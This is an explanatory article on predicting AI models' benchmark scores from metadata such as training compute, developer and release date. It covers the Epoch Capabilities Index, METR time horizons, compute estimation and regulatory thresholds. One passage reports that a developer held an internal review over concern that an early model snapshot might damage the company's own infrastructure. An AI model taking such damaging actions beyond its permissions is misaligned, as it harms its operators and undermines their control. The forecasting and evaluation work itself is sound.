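# Predicting an AI model's capabilities before it is released or tested

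## What the forecast is and when it is made

A large language model is a computer program that learns from text. Its developer chooses a design with adjustable values (parameters) and trains it on trillions of word fragments (tokens). The resulting system can answer questions, write code or operate a computer. Nobody can tell what it is able to do by inspecting its parameters, so developers and outside testers give it tasks and count its successes, which takes time, money and access to the model.

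A model's metadata includes roughly how much computation went into its training, who trained it, when it is due, and perhaps something about its architecture. These facts are available earlier than test results and are easier to obtain. The forecast uses only metadata to predict the model's score on a test. The model may already exist or still be planned, but the forecaster has no test results for it. A regulator may be in this position even when the developer already has many results.

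### Who knows what during a model's life

Before training starts, the developer reserves the chips and settles the size of the model and the amount of data, so it knows the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP) fairly closely. The European Union's AI Act relies on this by requiring a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model passes 10^25 FLOP or the developer expects it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of*. The Commission asks this early because large training runs involve "the upfront allocation of compute resources", as quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A regulator may therefore have a compute figure before the model exists. An outsider at this stage has the developer's name, its past release dates and some guesses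 about its data centres.

Pre-training, the long run over general text, comes next. The developer saves snapshots during the run and can test them, so it starts to learn what the model can do before the run ends. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's published report of its test results for that model, says that early signs during training suggested very strong general capabilities. These signs worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour internal review, to guard against the model damaging the company's own infrastructure, before it opened an early version to wide internal use on February 24, 2026. Most of the evaluations in the card come from the final snapshot, so staff had to decide how careful to be with the early version before those results existed.

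Post-training turns the raw model into an assistant through further tuning. It also changes test scores, but model metadata often leave it out. For example, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicts scores using compute figures that cover only pre-training.

A government may learn more than the public does during formal evaluation. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government organisations, for tests on cybersecurity, weapons and loss of control. In the United States, an executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary version of such access. Developers can let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. It is hard for outsiders to tell how the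 examination works. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had still not published it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

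People outside the developer can usually test a model once it is released, but releases are now more often limited. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card on April 7, 42 days after internal use began, but gave the model only to a limited set of partners. In June, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the US administration, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity* (O'Brien, 2026). In September, Google kept Gemini 4 Argon from the public, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (AFP, 2026). Outside testers without access have to rely on the developer's own numbers.

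Developers that publish a model's scores don't always publish its metadata. The training section of the Mythos Preview card describes the sources of the data and the web crawler that collected some of it, but gives neither compute nor parameter count. A little more information is public because of European law. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the types and quantities of training data, which hints at one factor in compute. An outsider may therefore know a model's precise scores but have only an estimate of its compute, which makes it harder to learn from past models how the two are related.

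The developer has only metadata to forecast from until it tests the first snapshots. A regulator has only metadata until it gets access to the model or sees test results, and everyone else until the developer publishes.

### Neighbouring problems

Most published forecasts about AI have tried to predict when it will reach some milestone. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) observes that the usual milestone was machine intelligence in general, for which no measure exists, and that most of these forecasts did poorly. It cites as an exception a 1995 forecast by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the human champion in 1997. Someone forecasting a particular model already knows roughly what the date will be and has to predict the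 model's capabilities instead.

Some forecasts are about whichever model leads on a given date, rather than a specific model from a specific developer. For example, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by the start of 2026 the best general-purpose models would solve 87% of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 54% with weak elicitation, meaning simple prompts and tools and little computing time during the test.

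Developers also predict training loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next token. They train a series of small models with the planned training recipe, fit a curve of loss against compute, and extend it to the full run. This requires experimental results that only the developer has. Predicting a score on a coding test from the loss is another step with its own error.

A third problem, filling the gaps in a tested model's record, looks similar but is much easier. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, or 23.3% of the possible cells. Their method recovered hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. For 27 models newer than the data behind the predictions, the median error was 4.83 points once five of the new model's scores were known. A forecaster has no such scores before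 testing. Pimpale and colleagues similarly note that two established methods, Observational Scaling Laws and Sloth, can make predictions for a new model family only after somebody has run several benchmarks on it.

### The quantities involved

Training a language model takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses this formula for all 809 models in its data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over half of the European threshold.

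A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SiliconANGLE describes one with 50 mathematics problems, each of which would take most mathematicians several weeks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on it. Each problem is worth two percentage points.

Scores like these cannot keep rising in a straight line, because they stop at 100%. Forecasters therefore convert a score p, written as a fraction, into log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and one of 90% has log-odds of about 2.2. On this scale, each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same amount. Mertens and colleagues estimate that it adds 0.79 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, when developer and release period stay the same. That would raise a score of 50% to 69%, but a score of 90% only to 95%.

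A residual is the difference between a model's actual score and its predicted score. If a rule predicts 70% and the model scores 76%, the residual is 6 points. Residuals in this field are large. Mertens and colleagues compared models after allowing for compute, release period and developer, and found that one at the 90th percentile still turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, that gap is about 1.3 in log-odds, equivalent to the difference between scoring 35% and 65%. They suggest fine-tuning, specialisation and experimentation as likely causes. Outsiders can see little of this before a test.

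Forecasters mostly summarize residuals with the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared residual. Residuals of 2, 4 and 12 points give an RMSE of 7.4, well above their median of 4, because squaring gives the largest one more weight. An RMSE of 0.10 means 10 percentage points.

A forecasting rule's error must be measured on models that were not used to fit the rule, or the error will look too small. A backtest does this with old data. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date and split them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method on the oldest group and predicted the second, then fitted on the two oldest and predicted the third, and so on. When they predicted benchmark scores directly from compute, the RMSE was 0.119 for frontier models, those with the best performance of their time.

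A backtest can also check an estimate of the near-top score among models with a given compute budget, rather than the score to expect from one of them. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) made such estimates in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. The estimates held up well on later models in four of six tasks, but in mathematical reasoning the near-top score kept rising.

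### Clinical and actuarial prediction

The practice of asking for a fixed rule before an expert's opinion comes from psychology. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book on forecasts such as whether a prisoner on parole will offend again or a student will get good grades. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) restates Meehl's question as whether a clinician or a rule built on past frequencies predicts better, given the same data and a short list of possible outcomes.

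Meehl separated the kind of data from the way of combining them, since a formula can use an interviewer's impression and a person can base a hunch on a test score. A prediction is clinical when a person combines the facts informally, "in the head" (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*). It is actuarial when a rule based on the record of earlier cases combines them the same way each time. Recht adds that many rules, such as an income limit for a tax credit, are mechanical but not actuarial. Similarly, a legal threshold at 10^25 FLOP sorts models mechanically without predicting a score for any of them.

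The earliest comparison of expert and statistical prediction that Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 Illinois parolees and counted the favourable ones. Prison psychiatrists did slightly better than this tally at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

A study by Theodore Sarbin is closer to the present problem. A clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 Minnesota freshmen by putting their school rank and an aptitude score into an equation derived from an earlier class's data. Counsellors had the same two numbers, many other tests and forms, and an interview with each student. The counsellors' predictions correlated with the grades at 0.35 for men and 0.69 for women, compared with 0.45 and 0.70 for the clerk's, which Meehl counted as a tie.

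In a passage reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl reports that the statistical rule did about as well as the clinician or better in all but one of 16 to 20 studies. Nearly all of those studies concerned schooling, repeat offending or recovery from psychosis, and he did not yet think a strong generalisation was justified. Later studies have mostly agreed with the early ones.

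For AI models, the counterpart of the clerk's equation is a metadata baseline, a formula fitted to past models and applied unchanged to the next one. It is unclear how far Meehl's result carries over. Recht argues that rules win almost by definition when the future resembles the past and forecasts are judged only on average accuracy. Both conditions are doubtful for AI models, because training methods change within a year or two and a regulator may care about one model far more than about the average. Pimpale and colleagues also had only 38 models in their backtest, compared with Burgess's 3,000 cases, and they add that the training compute of most frontier models is no longer public.

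Meehl supplied the standard example of what a rule misses. A table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg, and anyone who knows that will predict better than the table. Similarly, an expert who hears that a developer has overhauled its training method may have a good reason to depart from the rule. Experts can also be wrong about such exceptions, which is why Meehl wanted them scored like any other prediction.

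Three questions remain. How large is the error of a metadata baseline on models outside the data used to build it? Does judgment from experts or language models reduce that error? Which decisions can tolerate the error that remains? How much error is tolerable depends as much on the decision as on the forecast. A testing institute choosing which of two announced models to examine first can tolerate a ten-point error if the forecasts are thirty points apart. But if a rule imposes duties above a fixed score, the same error could change whether the rule applies to a model forecast to score within ten points of that threshold.

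## Choosing the score to predict

A ten-point error means little unless we know which score was predicted. A forecast of a score on a named test can be proved wrong, but someone who forecasts only that a developer's next model will be "much better at hacking" can always claim afterwards to have been right, because nobody defined "much better" beforehand.

Naming a test still leaves room for dispute about the score. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a score as the joint result of the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompts and tools, the computing budget during the test, and the judge who marks the answers. The same model can get a different score if any of the other factors changes.

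A forecaster can try to predict a single benchmark score, an index that combines many benchmarks, the length of task a model can complete, or the result of a test for some dangerous capability.

### A single benchmark

A single benchmark is the easiest target to check, but its score depends heavily on elicitation. Pimpale and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold (the software that passes a model its instructions and carries out its commands). The model had two command shells and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run. It solved about 33% of the tasks, while the best public scaffold known to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 62.2%. Top scaffolds typically use more computing time and often include prompts written for the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the bug and writing tests.

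The gap is 29 points, or 1.2 in log-odds. A forecaster who didn't know about the scaffold could have missed by that much, even with complete knowledge of the model. If the estimate by Mertens and colleagues for MMLU-Pro also held here, a developer would need about 30 times the training compute to gain as much. That comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ.

Thinking time has a similar effect. *Interpreting ECI*, by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, lists scores for many models at several settings. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 22% in its ordinary mode, 47% with up to 16,000 tokens of thinking and 58% with up to 64,000.

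The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Many cybersecurity tests count one attempt per task, but OpenAI counts a simulated network attack as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 20% under the first rule and 97% under the second.

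Because a model's score depends on its scaffold, a forecaster can either fix one scaffold for all models or predict the best published result. A fixed scaffold makes models comparable but probably understates what a determined user could get out of them. The best published result is closer to the best performance models can achieve, but nearly every data point then comes from a different scaffold.

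Errors in a benchmark can also keep the highest achievable score below 100%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for Tiers 1 to 3 of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A model that solved every sound problem in those tiers would have scored about 57%.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get so close to the ceiling that the scores no longer separate them. A forecast over a longer period needs a scale that outlives single tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most developed attempt at one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. Each model m has one number, its capability C. Each benchmark b has two, a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

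score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid function σ reverses the log-odds conversion, so α × (C − D) is the log-odds of the expected score. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope α sets how fast the score changes on either side of that point.

A program estimates capability, difficulty and slope, which nobody observes directly, by searching for the values that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the known ones. This works because some models have taken more than one test. Suppose an old model and a middling one have taken an easy test, and the middling one and a new one have taken a hard test. The middling model's two results indicate how much harder the second test is, so the program can place the old and new models on the same scale although they have no test in common. Ho and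 colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with three scores or fewer.

The scores don't determine where the scale starts or how large its unit is. For example, adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit doesn't use compute, release date or developer. This makes the index convenient for a metadata baseline, because any relationship between the index and compute is a finding about the models rather than a result of how the index was built.

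By September 2026 the index covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI uses each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort, so the index reflects the upper end of the performance testers have obtained. Epoch AI also rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero and known faulty questions do not lower the maximum possible score.

### From an index value to a benchmark score

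Suppose a forecast puts an upcoming model at ECI 150, and we want to convert that to a score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives ARC-AGI a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. The model is 4.6 points above the difficulty, and 0.21 × 4.6 is 0.97. The sigmoid of 0.97 is 0.72, so the expected score is 72%.

The expected score is 48% if the model's true index value turns out to be 145, and 88% if it is 155. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so its expected score rises only from 49% to 68% over the same ten index points. The same error in index points can therefore produce different errors in percentage points. On a multiple-choice test, the forecaster also has to convert the score adjusted for guessing back to a raw score. With four options, an adjusted score of 60% is a raw score of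 70%.

The formula gives an average, and individual models can score far from it. In the 2025 data behind *Interpreting ECI*, Claude Opus 4.1 in its ordinary mode, o3-mini at medium effort and an April preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash all had an index value of 138.6, but they scored 40%, 64% and 73% on OTIS Mock AIME. Even a perfect forecast of the index would have left the OTIS Mock AIME score uncertain by well over ten points.

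Saturation also limits the conversion. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026. The formula gives 99.8% on ARC-AGI at 174 and 98% at 164, so the test barely distinguishes two such models. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a toy model to convert in the other direction, from benchmark score to index value. In that model, a score of 50% on the private problems of FrontierMath Tier 4 fixes a model's index value to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95% fixes it only to within 4. The index stays precise for the most capable models only as long as Epoch AI keeps adding harder tests.

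### What changed in 2026

In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it fits the index to get better-justified uncertainty estimates, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026). The equation stayed the same. The old method found the single set of values that minimized squared error. The new Bayesian method produces a probability distribution for every capability, difficulty and slope. A model's published score is now the mean of its capability distribution, with a 90% credible interval, the range that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

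The new version also estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, so erratic benchmarks affect the result less. It assumes that scores vary most around 50% and least near 0% and 100%. To be included, a model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, whereas before it needed four scores of any size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they define the scale.

Epoch AI models scores with a beta distribution, which cannot produce exactly 0% or 100%, so its program changes a perfect score to 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this cut-off. This is plausible because 99% and 99.9% are 2.3 apart in log-odds, as far apart as 50% and 91%.

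A model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index can change after someone has forecast it. Epoch AI warns that this may happen even if the model has no new results, because all models are refitted together whenever data arrive. The Manifold prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* allows for such changes. It resolves to the latest official values at the end of the year, and if their meaning has changed, the resolver may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. It also matters who publishes the score, because Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index with its own private benchmarks, and according to online notes titled *Epoch AI*, its values are not directly comparable with the public ones.

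### Task length

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) calls this the task-completion time horizon. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it, and METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve of success against the logarithm of that time. GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes in METR's current version. Success falls gradually as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6 per doubling of task length, which would mean that a model with a 214-minute horizon still succeeds on about 35% of tasks twice as long.

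Unlike a percentage, a time horizon has no upper limit, and hours of human work are easier to picture than index points. In practice, though, METR does not have enough hard tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but people had been timed on only five of those 31. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Estimates near the top of the range also depend more on how the data are analysed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less.

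A new test version can affect a forecast by changing the scores of models already tested. When METR moved from version 1.0 to 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to random noise. It also switched testing software, which had a fairly small effect. On the new tasks, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

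Costa compared versions 1.0 and 1.1 on a logarithmic scale, using seven systems that had results on both. The fitted slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. If the slope were 1, every horizon would have changed by the same factor, and a forecaster could convert old values by multiplying. At 1.206, two models that differ by a factor of 2 in version 1.0 differ by a factor of about 2.3 in version 1.1, so past growth looks faster on the new scale although no model has changed. Seven systems are few for such a conclusion. Leaving out one system at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275, and Costa estimates that it would take about 31 systems to reliably detect a 10% departure from 1.

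The choice of scale can create or remove such a distortion. Costa compared six systems' scores on MMLU, an older knowledge test, and MMLU-Pro, its harder successor, and found a slope of 1.312 in percentages but 0.976 in log-odds. This is another reason to work in log-odds, though six systems are too few to show that the link holds in general.

A more basic problem for a forecaster who has only metadata is that a rule predicting METR horizons directly from compute would rest on a handful of cases. Of the 62 systems in Costa's sample, seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. None of the 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had a horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says METR may measure a model some time after its release or not at all.

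The horizon can instead be estimated from the index. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both measures, and checked it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variance (R² = 0.85), compared with 75% for scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. But they split the models at random, so the check is weak evidence of how well the line would predict the horizons of later models.

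### Does general capability stand in for dangerous capability?

A regulator usually cares less about a model's average score than about whether it can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or speed up AI research. The index is an imperfect substitute for measuring these abilities. They rise with general capability to some extent, but developers specialise. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, than its general capability implied, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) refits the data with four dimensions instead of one and finds separate axes for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work and older question-answering tests. The solution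 is not very stable, since four of the ten runs produced a somewhat different one.

The best evidence comes from cybersecurity. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI built a separate Cyber ECI, which adds 34 of them (*Domain-specific ECI*). In June 2026, using about fifteen benchmarks, Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the cyber trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Even with a cyber index, extending the trend would have produced too low a forecast for Mythos Preview. It is unclear whether the general index would have done worse, because the model may also have been ahead of the general trend.

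The seven-month figure in that analysis applies to the version of Mythos Preview that partners received in April. An earlier snapshot was very close to GPT-5.5, and some of the public disagreement about the model came from people comparing different versions. Many of the tests first used for the comparison were nearly saturated, and the gap became clear only on newer ones.

Those newer tests can be too hard to provide a baseline. On CyScenarioBench, where a model has to carry out a whole attack scenario, Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored 0%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 36.7%. A forecaster can't estimate a trend from scores that are all zero. The test also has to match the danger being forecast. Most of the fifteen benchmarks measure how well a model turns a known weakness into a working attack. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding weaknesses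 in source code, and Mythos Preview's advance in that skill was much less certain.

For AI research, the METR horizon is the closest of these measures, since its tasks cover software engineering and some machine-learning research. Its close relationship with the general index is encouraging, but that relationship covers only work that METR can set as a task and score. The general index is least useful for biology, because it includes the biology questions in GPQA Diamond but no established test of weapons-related knowledge or laboratory skill. A high index value is a reason to test a model for biological risk early, but it does not predict the result.

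Even a good score forecast may not tell people what they want to know, such as whether a company will judge a model to be high-risk. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how companies weigh evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. A forecast that a model will reach a company's high-risk level is therefore a forecast of the company's judgement as well as the model's capability, and it needs a separate probability.

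### What a forecast should state

- The model, and which snapshot or release of it.
- The benchmark or index, its version, and whose published result counts.
- The scaffold, tools, thinking budget and number of attempts, or else that the best published result counts.
- The unit, and any correction for guessing or faulty questions.
- A range with a probability attached.
- The date by which the result must appear, and what happens if nobody publishes one or the test changes.

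A forecast in this form might read: "There is an 80% probability that the first public release of this developer's next model will complete between 40% and 65% of runs on the current version of CyScenarioBench. The score used will be the uncorrected figure in the system card, with one attempt per task and the developer's own scaffold. The forecast is void if no such figure appears within 60 days of release or if the benchmark changes before then."

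## Collecting compute, developer, date and architecture data

After choosing what to predict, a forecaster collects four inputs: training compute, developer, release date and architecture. The developer knows all four before release, although it may still change the date. An outsider usually knows only the developer's name for certain and has to estimate the rest.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

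The first method counts operations with the formula given earlier, 6 × parameters × training tokens. About two of the six operations go into the model's prediction, and the other four into the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. Meta trained Llama 3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The second method starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts it at 30–50% for large training runs, because chips lose time waiting for memory and for the network. Meta reported 6.4 million chip-hours for Llama 3-70B, which covers both the number of chips and the time. In its notes on the model, Epoch AI took a peak speed of 990 trillion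 operations per second and assumed 43% utilisation, a little above what Meta had reached with a larger model:

(6.4 × 10^6 × 3,600 seconds) × (990 × 10^12) × 0.43 = 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

The hardware estimate is 56% higher than the count. The two would agree if utilisation had been about 28%. Epoch AI recorded the geometric mean of the two, 7.9 × 10^24. It generally prefers counting when it knows the number of parameters and training tokens, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation.

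The hardware method also depends on the number format. An H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a wrong guess about the format doubles or halves the estimate. Epoch AI and the European Commission both count every operation equally, whatever its format.

### How wrong the estimates can be

Developers can estimate a model's training compute much more accurately than outsiders can. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the AI Act, expects a developer's estimate to be accurate to within 30%, even if the developer makes it before training ends.

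Epoch AI gives outside estimates of training compute one of three grades, each meant as a 90% interval: within a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". The Chinese developer Zhipu AI said it had trained GLM-4 on ten trillion tokens but gave no parameter count. Epoch AI took a figure of 200 billion parameters from unsourced speculation, calculated 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and graded the result "likely". Its estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, so GPT-4 could be on either side of the European threshold.

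Mertens and colleagues found that MMLU-Pro scores rise by 0.79 in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, so the effect of such errors on a forecast can be calculated. If the forecast was 50%, it should have been 59% if the true compute was 3 times the estimate, 69% if it was 10 times the estimate and 76% if it was 31 times the estimate. The disagreement over Llama 3-70B would shift a forecast by less than four percentage points.

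Some published compute figures are useless for predicting capabilities because they were inferred from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI has little other information about a model, it fits curves of benchmark score against compute for well-documented models, then uses them to estimate the compute that would explain the model's scores. Using the result to study how scores depend on compute is circular and makes the relationship look tighter than it is. Epoch AI labels these estimates so that users can filter them out.

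### What a single compute figure leaves out

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the model's parameters. For these models, the counting formula should use the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has 236 billion parameters, a number that appears in its name, but only 21 billion are active for any one token. With 10.2 trillion training tokens, the correct estimate is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total would give 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is eleven times too high and above the European threshold.

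Reinforcement learning is a larger problem because the formula above covers only pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever led to success. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pre-training losses in December 2026. He points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. A table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives examples from that article. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Loss is not the same as compute, but a forecaster who knew only these models' pre-training compute would probably have ranked GPT-4.5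 too high.

Adding the compute of the later reinforcement learning stage helps only partly, because it is harder to estimate. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume much lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, since the chips spend most of the time generating answers. An outsider who assumes the usual 30–50% utilisation for the whole run will overestimate the compute used in reinforcement learning.

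A developer can also train a small model to imitate a stronger one, which is known as distillation. Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro, so Epoch AI says Flash's training compute implicitly includes Pro's. The European Commission, by contrast, lets developers leave out the parent model's compute. It does count the compute used to generate private training data, including data the developer discards, so if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, all 100 count. It doesn't count failed experiments. Compute figures from regulators, Epoch AI and developers may therefore use different definitions.

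Training compute does not include the compute a model uses to answer questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rise from 22% to 58% on competition mathematics, described above, came from longer thinking, with no change in training compute.

### Developer, date and architecture

The developer's name is a proxy for what a company's models have in common, such as its data, fine-tuning methods, engineers and the stronger models it can distil from. The name costs nothing to obtain and is almost always known in advance, but it can be hard to decide what counts as one developer. Mertens and colleagues gave each of ten large developers its own category and sorted the rest into three groups by their models' average compute, so a new developer gets the average of its group.

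It is also hard to decide which developer to record for a model built on another developer's model. Nous Research built Hermes 2 Theta on Meta's Llama 3-70B. Epoch AI lists Nous Research as the developer, but the compute it gives, 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is the same as for Llama 3-70B. The two models scored 37% and 38% on GPQA Diamond. In such cases it makes more sense to record the base model's developer, or both developers.

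The release date is a proxy for the methods known to the whole field when the model was made. Several dates could be used. The European Union's *Model Documentation Form*, which developers fill in under a voluntary code of practice, has separate fields for the first release anywhere and for release on the European market. A model may also have been in use inside the company for months before its release. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). One name can also cover several releases. In Epoch AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, the February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45% and the September version scored 58%.

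An error in a model's date affects a forecast less than an error in its compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress multiplied the effect of a given amount of compute by 7.5 between their first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 20 months apart. At that rate, a date that is off by three months should change a forecast near 50% by about three percentage points. But their data end in March 2025, and the rate may have changed since then.

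Architecture covers the type of model, its size, and the kinds of input it accepts. Anyone can look these up for an open-weight model, but outsiders may learn little more about a closed one than that it is a transformer, the standard design, and accepts images. These facts are mainly useful here for improving the compute estimate, as with DeepSeek's active parameters.

### Names, prices and data centres

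When the main inputs are missing, outsiders use weaker clues. A tier name such as Opus or Sonnet shows where a model stands in its developer's range, and a version number shows the order of release, but neither reliably indicates compute. The three Sonnet models above had nearly equal pre-training losses, and a developer can release a better model under a higher number without a larger training run.

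A forecaster can estimate a model's training compute from its expected price. This means assuming a profit margin to get the cost of running the model, working back from that cost to the number of active parameters, and then assuming a ratio of training tokens to parameters. Each assumption adds error. In early December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP, in many cases far less, as 机器之心 reports. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov had estimated 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models, partly from price and margins, but revised that to about a quarter as much in a comment on the Shortform. Nesov now guesses that Anthropic used a slower number format, half as much hardware and fewer tokens per parameter.

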